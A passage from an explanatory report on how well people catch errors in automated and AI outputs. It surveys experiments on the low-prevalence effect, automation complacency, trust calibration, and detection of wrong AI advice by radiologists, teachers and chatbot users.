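| | Target in 50% of displays | Target in 10% of displays |
|---|---|---|
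| Detection rate | 58% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.26 | 2.40 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.93 | 1.45 |
| Missed targets per 1,000 displays | 210 | 60 |

Sensitivity hardly changed, while the criterion rose by about half a unit. These people could tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they said "present" less readily. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found lower sensitivity for rare targets, but the change was extremely small compared with the shift in the criterion. It therefore attributes the effect mainly to the criterion, as earlier work did.

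What looks like a shifted criterion may partly be early quitting. Someone who rarely finds anything may stop searching before looking at every object. They then miss targets they never looked at and raise fewer false alarms because they inspect fewer harmless objects. Hits and false alarms both fall, as they do when a person becomes more reluctant to report a target. Search times can help to separate the two explanations. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people took an average of 2.76 seconds to reject a display with no target in ordinary blocks and 2.99 seconds in blocks with measures against the effect. The longer search time fits the idea that they would otherwise have stopped too soon.

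Early quitting can't be the whole explanation, because the low prevalence effect also occurs when people monitor a changing display continuously and have no separate searches to break off. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied this setting in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*. They attribute the effect there to the activation threshold, which is roughly how strongly an object must stand out before a person responds to it. Habit also contributes in some experiments. An observer who has pressed the "absent" key many times in a row may press it again before they have finished looking. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on hundreds of drafts could make the same mistake.

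How long people search before giving up also depends on how quickly they found earlier targets. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, point out that searchers outside the laboratory rarely learn what they missed and may know only what they found. To imitate this, the researchers tracked participants' gaze and secretly inserted a target near it, which let them control how long the target took to find. The average time to find a target affected how long participants searched before giving up, but the variability of that time did not. A reviewer who quickly finds only obvious errors could therefore get used to searching too briefly for the others.

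The last row of the table shows that the number of missed targets per 1,000 displays fell from 210 to 60. The detection rate also fell, from 58% to 40%, but far fewer displays contained a target. In the baggage experiment, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when targets were 50 times rarer, but the number of missed targets per image still fell by a factor of about 12.

### How reliable an aid must be to help

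All these experiments measure what share of failures people catch. Wickens and Dixon (2007) instead reviewed experiments on whether people perform better with an imperfect aid than without one. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that an aid less than about 70% to 75% reliable may cause more errors and inefficiency, and that people may do worse with it than on their own.

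An assistant that is right 98% of the time is far above that range, as were Google's AI Overviews at 91% in the Oumi test. People who supervise such assistants can expect to benefit on average, even if they catch few of the errors. But the threshold summarises many different tasks, and for any one task it depends on how well the person does alone. Someone who is right 95% of the time does worse by following an aid that is right 85% of the time, while someone who can only guess between two options gains from any aid that is right more than half the time.

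Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 36 students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. The students did this with advice that was right 82% of the time, with advice that was right 50% of the time, and with no advice. They answered more slowly with the 50% advice, which contains no information, than with no advice. Even when the advice was right, it did not make their decisions more efficient, on a measure based on response times.

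The researchers excluded four of the 36 students because those four got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that they were not engaged in the task. Heavy reliance on the aid could produce the same scores, so the remaining data may understate how often people follow wrong advice.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment closer to the work of a reviewer. Each of 193 people directed 120 simulated missions, choosing between two uninhabited vehicles. A program recommended one and showed its reasoning. Its information was accurate in 65% of missions for some participants and in 90% for others. People with the more reliable program decided faster and were better at accepting correct advice while correctly judging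 the program's information. But high reliability was also associated with misuse, the acceptance of wrong advice, and showing the program's calculations in more detail did not prevent this.

Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. People supervised a swarm of vehicles with the help of automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. When the automation was more reliable, they correctly accepted more of its advice, accepted more advice without verifying it, and misused the automation more.

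### Higher degrees of automation

People react to how much of a task a machine does as well as to how often it fails. A machine with a low degree of automation might highlight relevant information, while one with a high degree chooses an action and carries it out. In a 2014 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, performance improved as long as the machine worked, but people coped worse when it failed.

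Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe several ways people can mishandle automation failures. They stop monitoring the automation and don't notice the failure, or they follow its recommendations without looking at the data behind them. At higher degrees of automation, they may also fail to understand what the machine is doing when it fails, and then intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

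The 1992 report's experiment with automated steering, gauges and fuel also tested whether automation harmed later manual performance, and found no lasting harm. Participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten minutes and then took it back. They went through this cycle four times, and did not perform significantly worse after taking the task back than before. But the breaks were short and participants kept returning to the manual task, so the result doesn't show how well a lawyer would spot a bad clause after a year of reading contracts drafted by an AI assistant.

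### Moray and Inagaki's objection

In a 2000 paper, Moray and Inagaki argued that missed failures don't prove "complacency", a word that suggests people watched less than they should have. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention, and will miss some failures even if they divide it as well as possible. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that people looked at the automated display less often than an optimal monitor would. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki as writing that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator" for missing signals.

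Each gauge fault in the 1992 experiment lasted ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every ten seconds could catch them all. Someone who glanced every 20 seconds would catch half, and every 40 seconds, a quarter. The 87.5% system left two faults per ten minutes to the person, so only one in 30 glances at ten-second intervals would reveal a fault. With the 56.25% system, about one in nine would. Glancing that often is worthwhile only if missing a fault does more damage than 30 glances do to the steering, or nine glances with the less reliable system. The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel and also to supervise the automation, which doesn't settle how much worse their steering could get for the sake of catching a fault. The same trade-off appears in Lijo's model of checking time for AI drafts.

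In the 1992 experiment, however, people who had seven failures in every block did no better than people who had two, although a purely rational person would watch more closely when failures are more frequent. The constant group as a whole also did worse than the varying group, which averaged four and a half failures per block. Failure frequency alone can't explain this pattern, but a fixed first impression of the machine can.

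*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. That can happen if missing a fault is serious enough to justify frequent glances in every condition. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not fit with complacency, since growing trust should have made it less efficient. The results support Moray and Inagaki's doubt that complacency caused the poor monitoring, but not the idea that the monitoring was good.

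Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking experiments in which people who missed failures had looked less at the automated display than people who caught them. Gouraud and colleagues cite others in which people looked at the underlying information less often with automation than when doing the task by hand. Both findings could reflect complacency or a sensible decision to look elsewhere. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a standard for how often people should have looked.

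Two attempts to solve the problem moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, but people still missed failures with the display in view. Merritt and colleagues infer that attention matters as well as where people look. A model that treats every glance as a successful check therefore overestimates what a person will catch. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports that people supervising automation move their eyes differently when they have given up on the task than when their alertness has declined, which could help future studies tell the two states apart.

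The dispute is partly about responsibility. If an employer gives a reviewer too many other tasks, the reviewer may divide their attention as well as anyone could and still miss most errors. The employer then has no reason to blame the reviewer, even though as many errors get through as if the reviewer had been careless.

### From dials to text

Rarity probably has similar effects on people who read AI text. The prevalence effect appears with luggage, letters and medical images, so it is unlikely to depend on the kind of target. Reviewers of text also seldom learn about the errors they missed, and many do other work at the same time, which is when people monitored the gauges badly. Boredom affects reading too. In studies that Gouraud and colleagues cite, people whose minds wandered while reading understood less of the text and reacted less to difficulties in it.

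The effects may differ in size when people check AI outputs. A fault in the simulator disappeared after ten seconds, while a wrong figure in a summary remains there to be found. But participants knew what a normal gauge looked like and could recognise a fault at a glance, which is harder with a wrong figure because it can look just like a right one.

A gauge shows only a reading, whereas an AI assistant can support a wrong conclusion with fluent reasons that may persuade an attentive reader. The vehicle program in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues came closest to this because it displayed calculations that were sometimes wrong. Participants had up to 60 seconds for each decision and learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, but the additional detail did not stop them from misusing the more reliable program. Having no other task was enough for people to monitor gauges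 well, but a reviewer who only checks text may still miss errors without something independent to compare it with.

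## Experiments on how people adjust their trust

Reviewers who can't check every output must choose which ones to check, and that choice depends on how much they trust the assistant. Experiments have linked this trust to the assistant's record, the user's idea of where it fails, comparisons with human ability, and the tone and length of its answers. Most of these experiments date from before 2025, and some used language models that are now obsolete. Others used simulated assistants, and their results stay relevant longer because they concern how people react, though people's expectations of AI may have changed too.

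### The assistant's record

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 US adults responded to an AI tool's successes and failures. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

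| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Average winnings at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors lowered the bids only slightly. Between the top and bottom rows, the value of using the tool fell by $0.20, while the average bid fell by $0.06. The bids don't measure what success rate people expected, because dislike of risk or doubts about being able to write a good prompt may also have lowered them.

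The errors were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Anthis and colleagues had predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off more because they are more surprising. The average bids were $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.161). In a questionnaire, easy-task errors lowered people's expectations of AI more than hard-task errors did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task errors.

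To explain this, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between how closely a tool's pattern of failure matches users' expectations and how clearly users can see that pattern. A calculator is quite unlike a person, but its users know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. Both patterns in the experiment were easy to see because participants watched the diagrams get steadily harder or steadily easier, so the result provides little evidence about unpredictable errors. Anthis and colleagues leave randomly distributed errors to future work, but expect errors without a visible pattern to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do.

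They also had no group that saw a flawless record, so they couldn't measure the effect of a first error. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, suggests that this effect could be large. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) summarise 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when they noticed that it forecast better than a person. Inkpen and colleagues also cite evidence that people overestimate the error rate of a machine that is only occasionally wrong. But other studies have found algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to an algorithm's forecast than to an equivalent human one.

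*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) followed trust over a longer series of answers. Participants judged 60 answers from a simulated assistant that was normally right 70% of the time. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Each answer came with a confidence score. Participants said whether they thought the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result.

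The scores normally ranged from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer with a score above 45% would have judged about 91% of the answers correctly. The control group judged 89% correctly, so people can use a good case-by-case signal almost perfectly when they learn the result each time.

A second group saw five wrong answers in a row with scores of 70% or more, after ten normal answers. Members of this group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged only 78% of the answers correctly. Their bets stayed lower for the rest of the game, although the scores were as informative as before. Right answers with low scores also reduced trust, but less. The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

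| Confident errors in a row | Change in the average bet | Later earnings per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 cents (not significant) | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 2.9 cents |

For an assistant that is rarely wrong, the relevant row is the one with a single error. If 2% of outputs are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that any five given consecutive outputs are all wrong is about 3 in a billion. The estimated drop after one error is too uncertain to confirm or rule out algorithm aversion.

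Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. A user who finds a wrong figure may therefore become more suspicious of everything the assistant writes. The user could then check more, but still wouldn't know where the next error is.

Developers can also tell users how accurate an assistant is. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach studied such statements in large randomised experiments with laypeople, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). According to Inkpen and colleagues, both stated and observed accuracy affect trust, and observed accuracy can change the effect of stated accuracy. When errors are rare, a figure from careful testing deserves more weight than the few outputs a user has checked.

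### Learning where an assistant fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of whether people can learn where an assistant fails. Their paper, *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, is unrelated to the 2026 restaurant experiment with the same main title. They define an AI's error boundary as the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A user's mental model is a guess at that line, based on the features the user can see.

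Error boundaries differ in simplicity, which the paper calls parsimony. An AI that fails only on older patients with high blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that also fails on younger patients with low blood pressure. They also differ in randomness, or stochasticity. A boundary has no randomness if the AI fails on every older patient with high blood pressure and on nobody else, but it has some if the AI fails on only 90% of them. Errors can also look random because the user can't see the feature that causes them.

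Bansal and colleagues tested these properties in a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes passed by, and an AI named Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. The player could accept the label or press a "compute" button that always gave the correct label. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an error was below 20%. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could learn when Marvin failed but not how to do the task themselves.

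One player's Marvin failed on all small circles. The player first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and settled on the correct rule after about 45 rounds. Players scored lower when the boundary consisted of two such combinations of features instead of one, and their scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased.

Randomness did the most damage when errors occurred on both sides of the boundary. The payoffs show what players could gain in each version by accepting a label:

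| Chance of error inside the failure region | Chance of error outside it | Average value of accepting inside | Average value of accepting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three versions, the share of players who made the right choice rose during the game, although learning was harder when Marvin was sometimes right inside the region. In the last version, the share stayed close to 50%. A player who knew the boundary could have been right in about 85% of rounds by computing inside the region and accepting outside it. But each of Marvin's errors outside the region looked like evidence against this rule, and accepting there earned little, so players had less reason to keep following it.

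Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Some of the excluded players may have tried but failed to learn, in which case the published results are too favourable.

In this game, a mental model of Marvin's errors is worth much less when errors are rare. If Marvin is wrong 20% of the time, a player who always accepts earns nothing on average, while one who knows exactly where the errors are earns 3.2 cents a round. If Marvin is wrong 2% of the time, always accepting earns 3.6 cents and knowing where the errors are earns 3.92 cents. That knowledge is then worth only a tenth as much, unless each error does more harm. At the 2% error rate, an error would have to cost $1.96 instead of $0.16 for always accepting to earn nothing on average.

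When a developer updates an AI, what users have learned about its errors can become out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same group raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through a game of 150 objects. Scores rose if the new version failed only where the old one had. If it failed in new places, players did worse than those who kept the old version. Either update would have helped a player who always accepted Marvin's recommendations, so the players who lost were those who had learned where the old version failed.

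Retraining a real system on more data can make it fail on many cases it used to get right. The researchers trained two types of model on 200 examples and again on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. Depending on the task and the type of model, the new version was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old one had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training preserved more of the old version's correct answers, and the first gains came with little loss of accuracy.

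Marvin's players could look for a simple rule about shapes and colours, but users of a more complex AI may form a wrong idea of its weaknesses and keep it. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, asked people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II to play alongside an AI helper. Participants could choose when to use the helper, so they had good reason to learn its strengths and weaknesses. The researchers found no evidence that practice alone significantly improved participants' understanding of when the helper would do well, and they describe some of the ideas they had to correct as "impressively wrong". Participants' understanding and scores both improved after they saw explanations of what had driven the helper's actions.

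The researchers had themselves misjudged one of their earlier AIs, which played the arcade game Amidar and appeared to dodge its enemies by turning into side streets at the last moment. When they changed the board slightly, for example by marking one part as already visited, its score collapsed. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general strategy for avoiding enemies.

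People who know the subject can sometimes catch an AI assistant's errors without understanding the assistant. Inkpen and colleagues gave volunteers in an Alzheimer's research project three AI assistants with equal accuracy but different mixes of error. The volunteers watched video clips and judged whether blood was flowing or stalled in a vessel of a mouse's brain. They were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they found it easier to reject advice from an assistant that tended to call flowing vessels stalled. Highly skilled volunteers could generally tell when to follow the advice, while novices improved but remained less accurate than the AI.

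According to *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Generalising from human ability

Users who have seen only a few of an assistant's answers have to guess how well it will handle other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make this guess the human generalisation function. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 examples this way, using questions from 79 tasks.

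For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one did not change anyone's view of whether it would answer the other correctly. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these changes, and the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The predictions also reflected how hard the questions seem to people. For example, people who saw the AI get a basic question about colour wrong were predicted to doubt it on a complex chemistry question, but a right answer was predicted to hardly affect their view.

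Using one answer to predict how someone will do on another question may work well for people, but it can fail with language models. The model Llama 2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. In one puzzle it also kept track of football players who swapped positions, but it failed an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, the right answer had made participants more confident that the model would get the other question right.

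A more capable model can do worse at the work people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The first makes no errors if users give it only arithmetic, but if they assume the second can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third wrong.

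To test real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs would match each model's answers. If b is a person's belief that an answer will be right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for one answer is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α sets how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to believe a right one. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits one who demands 99%. The researchers averaged these scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1:

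| Model | Score at a threshold of 50% | Score at a threshold of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the differences at 99% are small and come from only 500 question pairs per model. The rescaling also removes most of the benefit of making fewer errors. At the 99% threshold, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted the wrong answers. On average, people gave GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's roughly 61%.

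The result is therefore closer to a detection rate than to an escape rate. Suppose GPT-4 were wrong on 20% of questions and Alpaca on 60%. Users who gave both models the same questions would believe about three times as many wrong answers from Alpaca. GPT-4 would do more harm only if its successes led people to use it for many more tasks or for more dangerous ones. All these models are now obsolete, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalisations to change as they get to know language models better.

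People also expect AI to perform more consistently than humans do. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 participants answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate the score of either an AI or another person on each set. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 points and another person to beat it by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less than another person's between topics such as art history and mathematics. People who expect this have little reason to look for topics on which the AI does badly.

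Feedback after each set corrected most of these expectations within four to six sets. But even after all 16 sets, participants rated a highly accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person. At work, users rarely get a complete score after every dozen answers, so their expectations may take much longer to adjust.

### Tone and length

An answer's wording could tell a reviewer which outputs to doubt, provided it reflects the model's own confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared that confidence with the confidence of people who read the model's explanations. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's score. The researchers then calculated the AUROC of each kind of confidence (0.5 is no better than chance):

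| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities thus contained information about errors that readers didn't get from the explanations. Readers of the multiple-choice explanations were also overconfident in the answers. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

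In a further experiment, the explanations varied in length and in how sure they said the model was ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). Readers trusted an answer more when the explanation was longer or more confidently worded. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

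The wording in this experiment didn't depend on the model's actual confidence. To estimate what would happen if it did, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the responses in which the two happened to match. For these responses, readers' confidence was better calibrated and more accurately distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with the original explanations. However, no participant used an assistant whose wording was consistently informative, so the analysis can't show how people would respond once they had learned to rely on it.

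Knowing which answers were doubtful also didn't help people find the right ones. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and matched wording didn't make those answers more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and a warning is useful only to a reviewer who has the knowledge or sources to act on it. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases and the model in 39%.

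Getting an assistant to word its confidence accurately is also difficult. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models put likelihood and uncertainty into words. The models' wording was generally consistent but poorly calibrated, particularly for uncertainty, and giving the models results from statistical methods wasn't enough to correct this. Showing confidence as a number would avoid the wording problem, if the number is informative.

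### Signals that pick out rare errors

An assistant's record is the same for every output, so it can't help a reviewer to pick out a rare error. For the reviewer with time to check 50 of 500 summaries, ten of them wrong, the table estimates how many of the ten errors would be among the 50 that each signal makes look most doubtful:

| Signal | AUROC | Errors among the 50 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's overall record | 0.50 | 1 |
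| How convincing each summary seems to the reader | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| The model's confidence, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues | 0.75 | 3.6 |
| The simulated scores in the betting game | 0.96 | 8 |

The second and third rows are based on the assumptions that the distributions are bell-shaped and that signals measured on hard questions work as well on routine summaries. The last row uses the betting game's own distribution of simulated scores. Real confidence scores were much less informative than these, so the game is better evidence of how well people can use a good signal than of what current assistants give them.

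Choosing which summaries to check by how convincing they seem would be only slightly better than picking at random. Using the model's confidence to choose would roughly double the number of errors found, but more than six of the ten would still be among the 450 summaries that nobody checks. Knowing which inputs the assistant tends to fail on could work better than either method, but the reviewer can see no pattern in this example's errors.

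These experiments also gave people far more errors to learn from than a good assistant would. The lowest error rate in the diagram experiment was 10%, and Marvin's error rate started at 20%. Players of the betting game and the assembly-line game learned after every choice whether the AI had been right. A reviewer who accepts a wrong summary usually doesn't find out, and so counts it as one the assistant got right.

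## Experiments on whether people catch wrong AI outputs

The betting and assembly-line games measured how people learn about an assistant over many rounds. Other experiments show people a wrong output and record how they respond. The most useful ones report both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Many report only the accuracy of people's final answers, which also depends on whether people can correct the errors they notice.

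### Recruiters, doctors and teachers

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* comes closest to testing whether a better AI can make the final result worse. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and gave them recommendations from algorithms of different quality. Compared with recruiters who had the worse algorithm, those with the better one assessed the candidates less accurately, spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to select the candidate the algorithm recommended. This fits the model in the same paper, in which people pay less attention as the AI improves. But the accuracy result covers all the CVs, so it doesn't show what share of the algorithm's errors each group caught.

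In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues examined cases with right and wrong advice separately. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
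|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. The last column is a lower limit on the detection rate, because a radiologist could reject the suggested rating but choose another wrong one.

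Doctors can also give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were. The estimates did not always improve diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. An estimated probability isn't simply right or wrong, so this experiment has no error rate or detection rate to compare with those from the other experiments.

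In a randomised trial from 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six case descriptions with ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group whose recommendations had no errors. All of the physicians had been trained to use AI, so training alone didn't protect them. The scores measure the effect of the errors, but not how many of them the physicians noticed.

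In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people correct a mistake less when they think an AI made it. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a pupil's exercise in their own subject, together with a recommended mark of 5. Some teachers read that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. The mark was too harsh for some teachers' pupils, who had answered four of the five questions correctly and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, who had answered only one correctly and deserved a 2.

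The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance that remained between the teacher's revised mark and the fair one. The results differed for harsh and lenient marks:

- When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label than with the human label.
- When the mark was too lenient, there was no statistically significant difference between the two labels, as The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports.

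The AI label made teachers correct harsh marks less. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh mark one point too low on average, they would leave the same mark from an algorithm about 1.2 points too low. The experiment found no reliable effect for lenient marks. Teachers may be reluctant to lower a pupil's mark whoever suggested it, which would limit the label's effect.

Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* presents the result as challenging the assumption that human oversight is enough to prevent AI mistakes. The result for harsh marks supports this, but the headline is too broad because the label had no clear effect on lenient marks. The 22% compares two sources of the same wrong mark, so it is not the share of errors that teachers missed. A teacher who raised a harsh 5 to a 7, for example, would have noticed the error without fully correcting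 it.

### Cognitive surrender

Experts usually have their own way of reaching an answer, but members of the public may ask a chatbot before trying to work out the answer themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They tested for it in three experiments, in which a total of 1,372 participants answered seven reasoning problems with a chatbot available in the survey.

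The problems were the kind with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation in both cases. Participants were not told that it was wrong about half the time.

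In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When it was wrong, they followed it in 79.8% of cases and overrode it in 20.2%. When it was right, they overrode it in 7.3%. Treating an override as an objection gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and the two measures of signal detection theory for all three experiments:

| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
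|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 2, 30 seconds per problem | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| 3, no pay for accuracy | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

In most conditions, people could barely tell the chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones. Under time pressure, they overrode right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, although this may be due to chance or to answers that timed out. The third experiment gave one group $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them after every problem whether they had been right. This group overrode twice as many wrong answers as the other group and fewer right ones, so its members had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money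 from that of the feedback.

Overriding the chatbot didn't always lead to the right answer. Across all three experiments, when participants had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the results were:

| | All conditions | With pay and feedback | With a 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer | 73.2% | 57.9% | 80.0% |
| Overrode it and answered correctly | 19.7% | 37.1% | 6.2% |
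| Overrode it and still answered wrongly | 7.1% | about 5% | 13.8% |

About a quarter of all overrides ended in a different wrong answer, and with a 30-second limit more than two thirds did.

These figures probably exaggerate the chatbot's influence. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give by themselves, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake anyway. People may also have consulted it more on problems they found hard. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a better estimate of the harm. Participants with access to the chatbot got 31.5% of the problems right when it would give a wrong answer, 14 percentage points below the group without one.

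Even so, the chatbot improved overall accuracy. On problems it would answer correctly, participants with access to it got 71.0% right, 25 points more than without it. Half of its answers were wrong, so average accuracy with it was about 51%, compared with 46% without it. On these figures, access would have lowered accuracy only if the chatbot had been wrong more than about 64% of the time. Participants missed most of its errors but still did better with it because they often got the problems wrong on their own.

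Participants with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less, but there was no such link in the second.

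### Access to AI and "I don't know"

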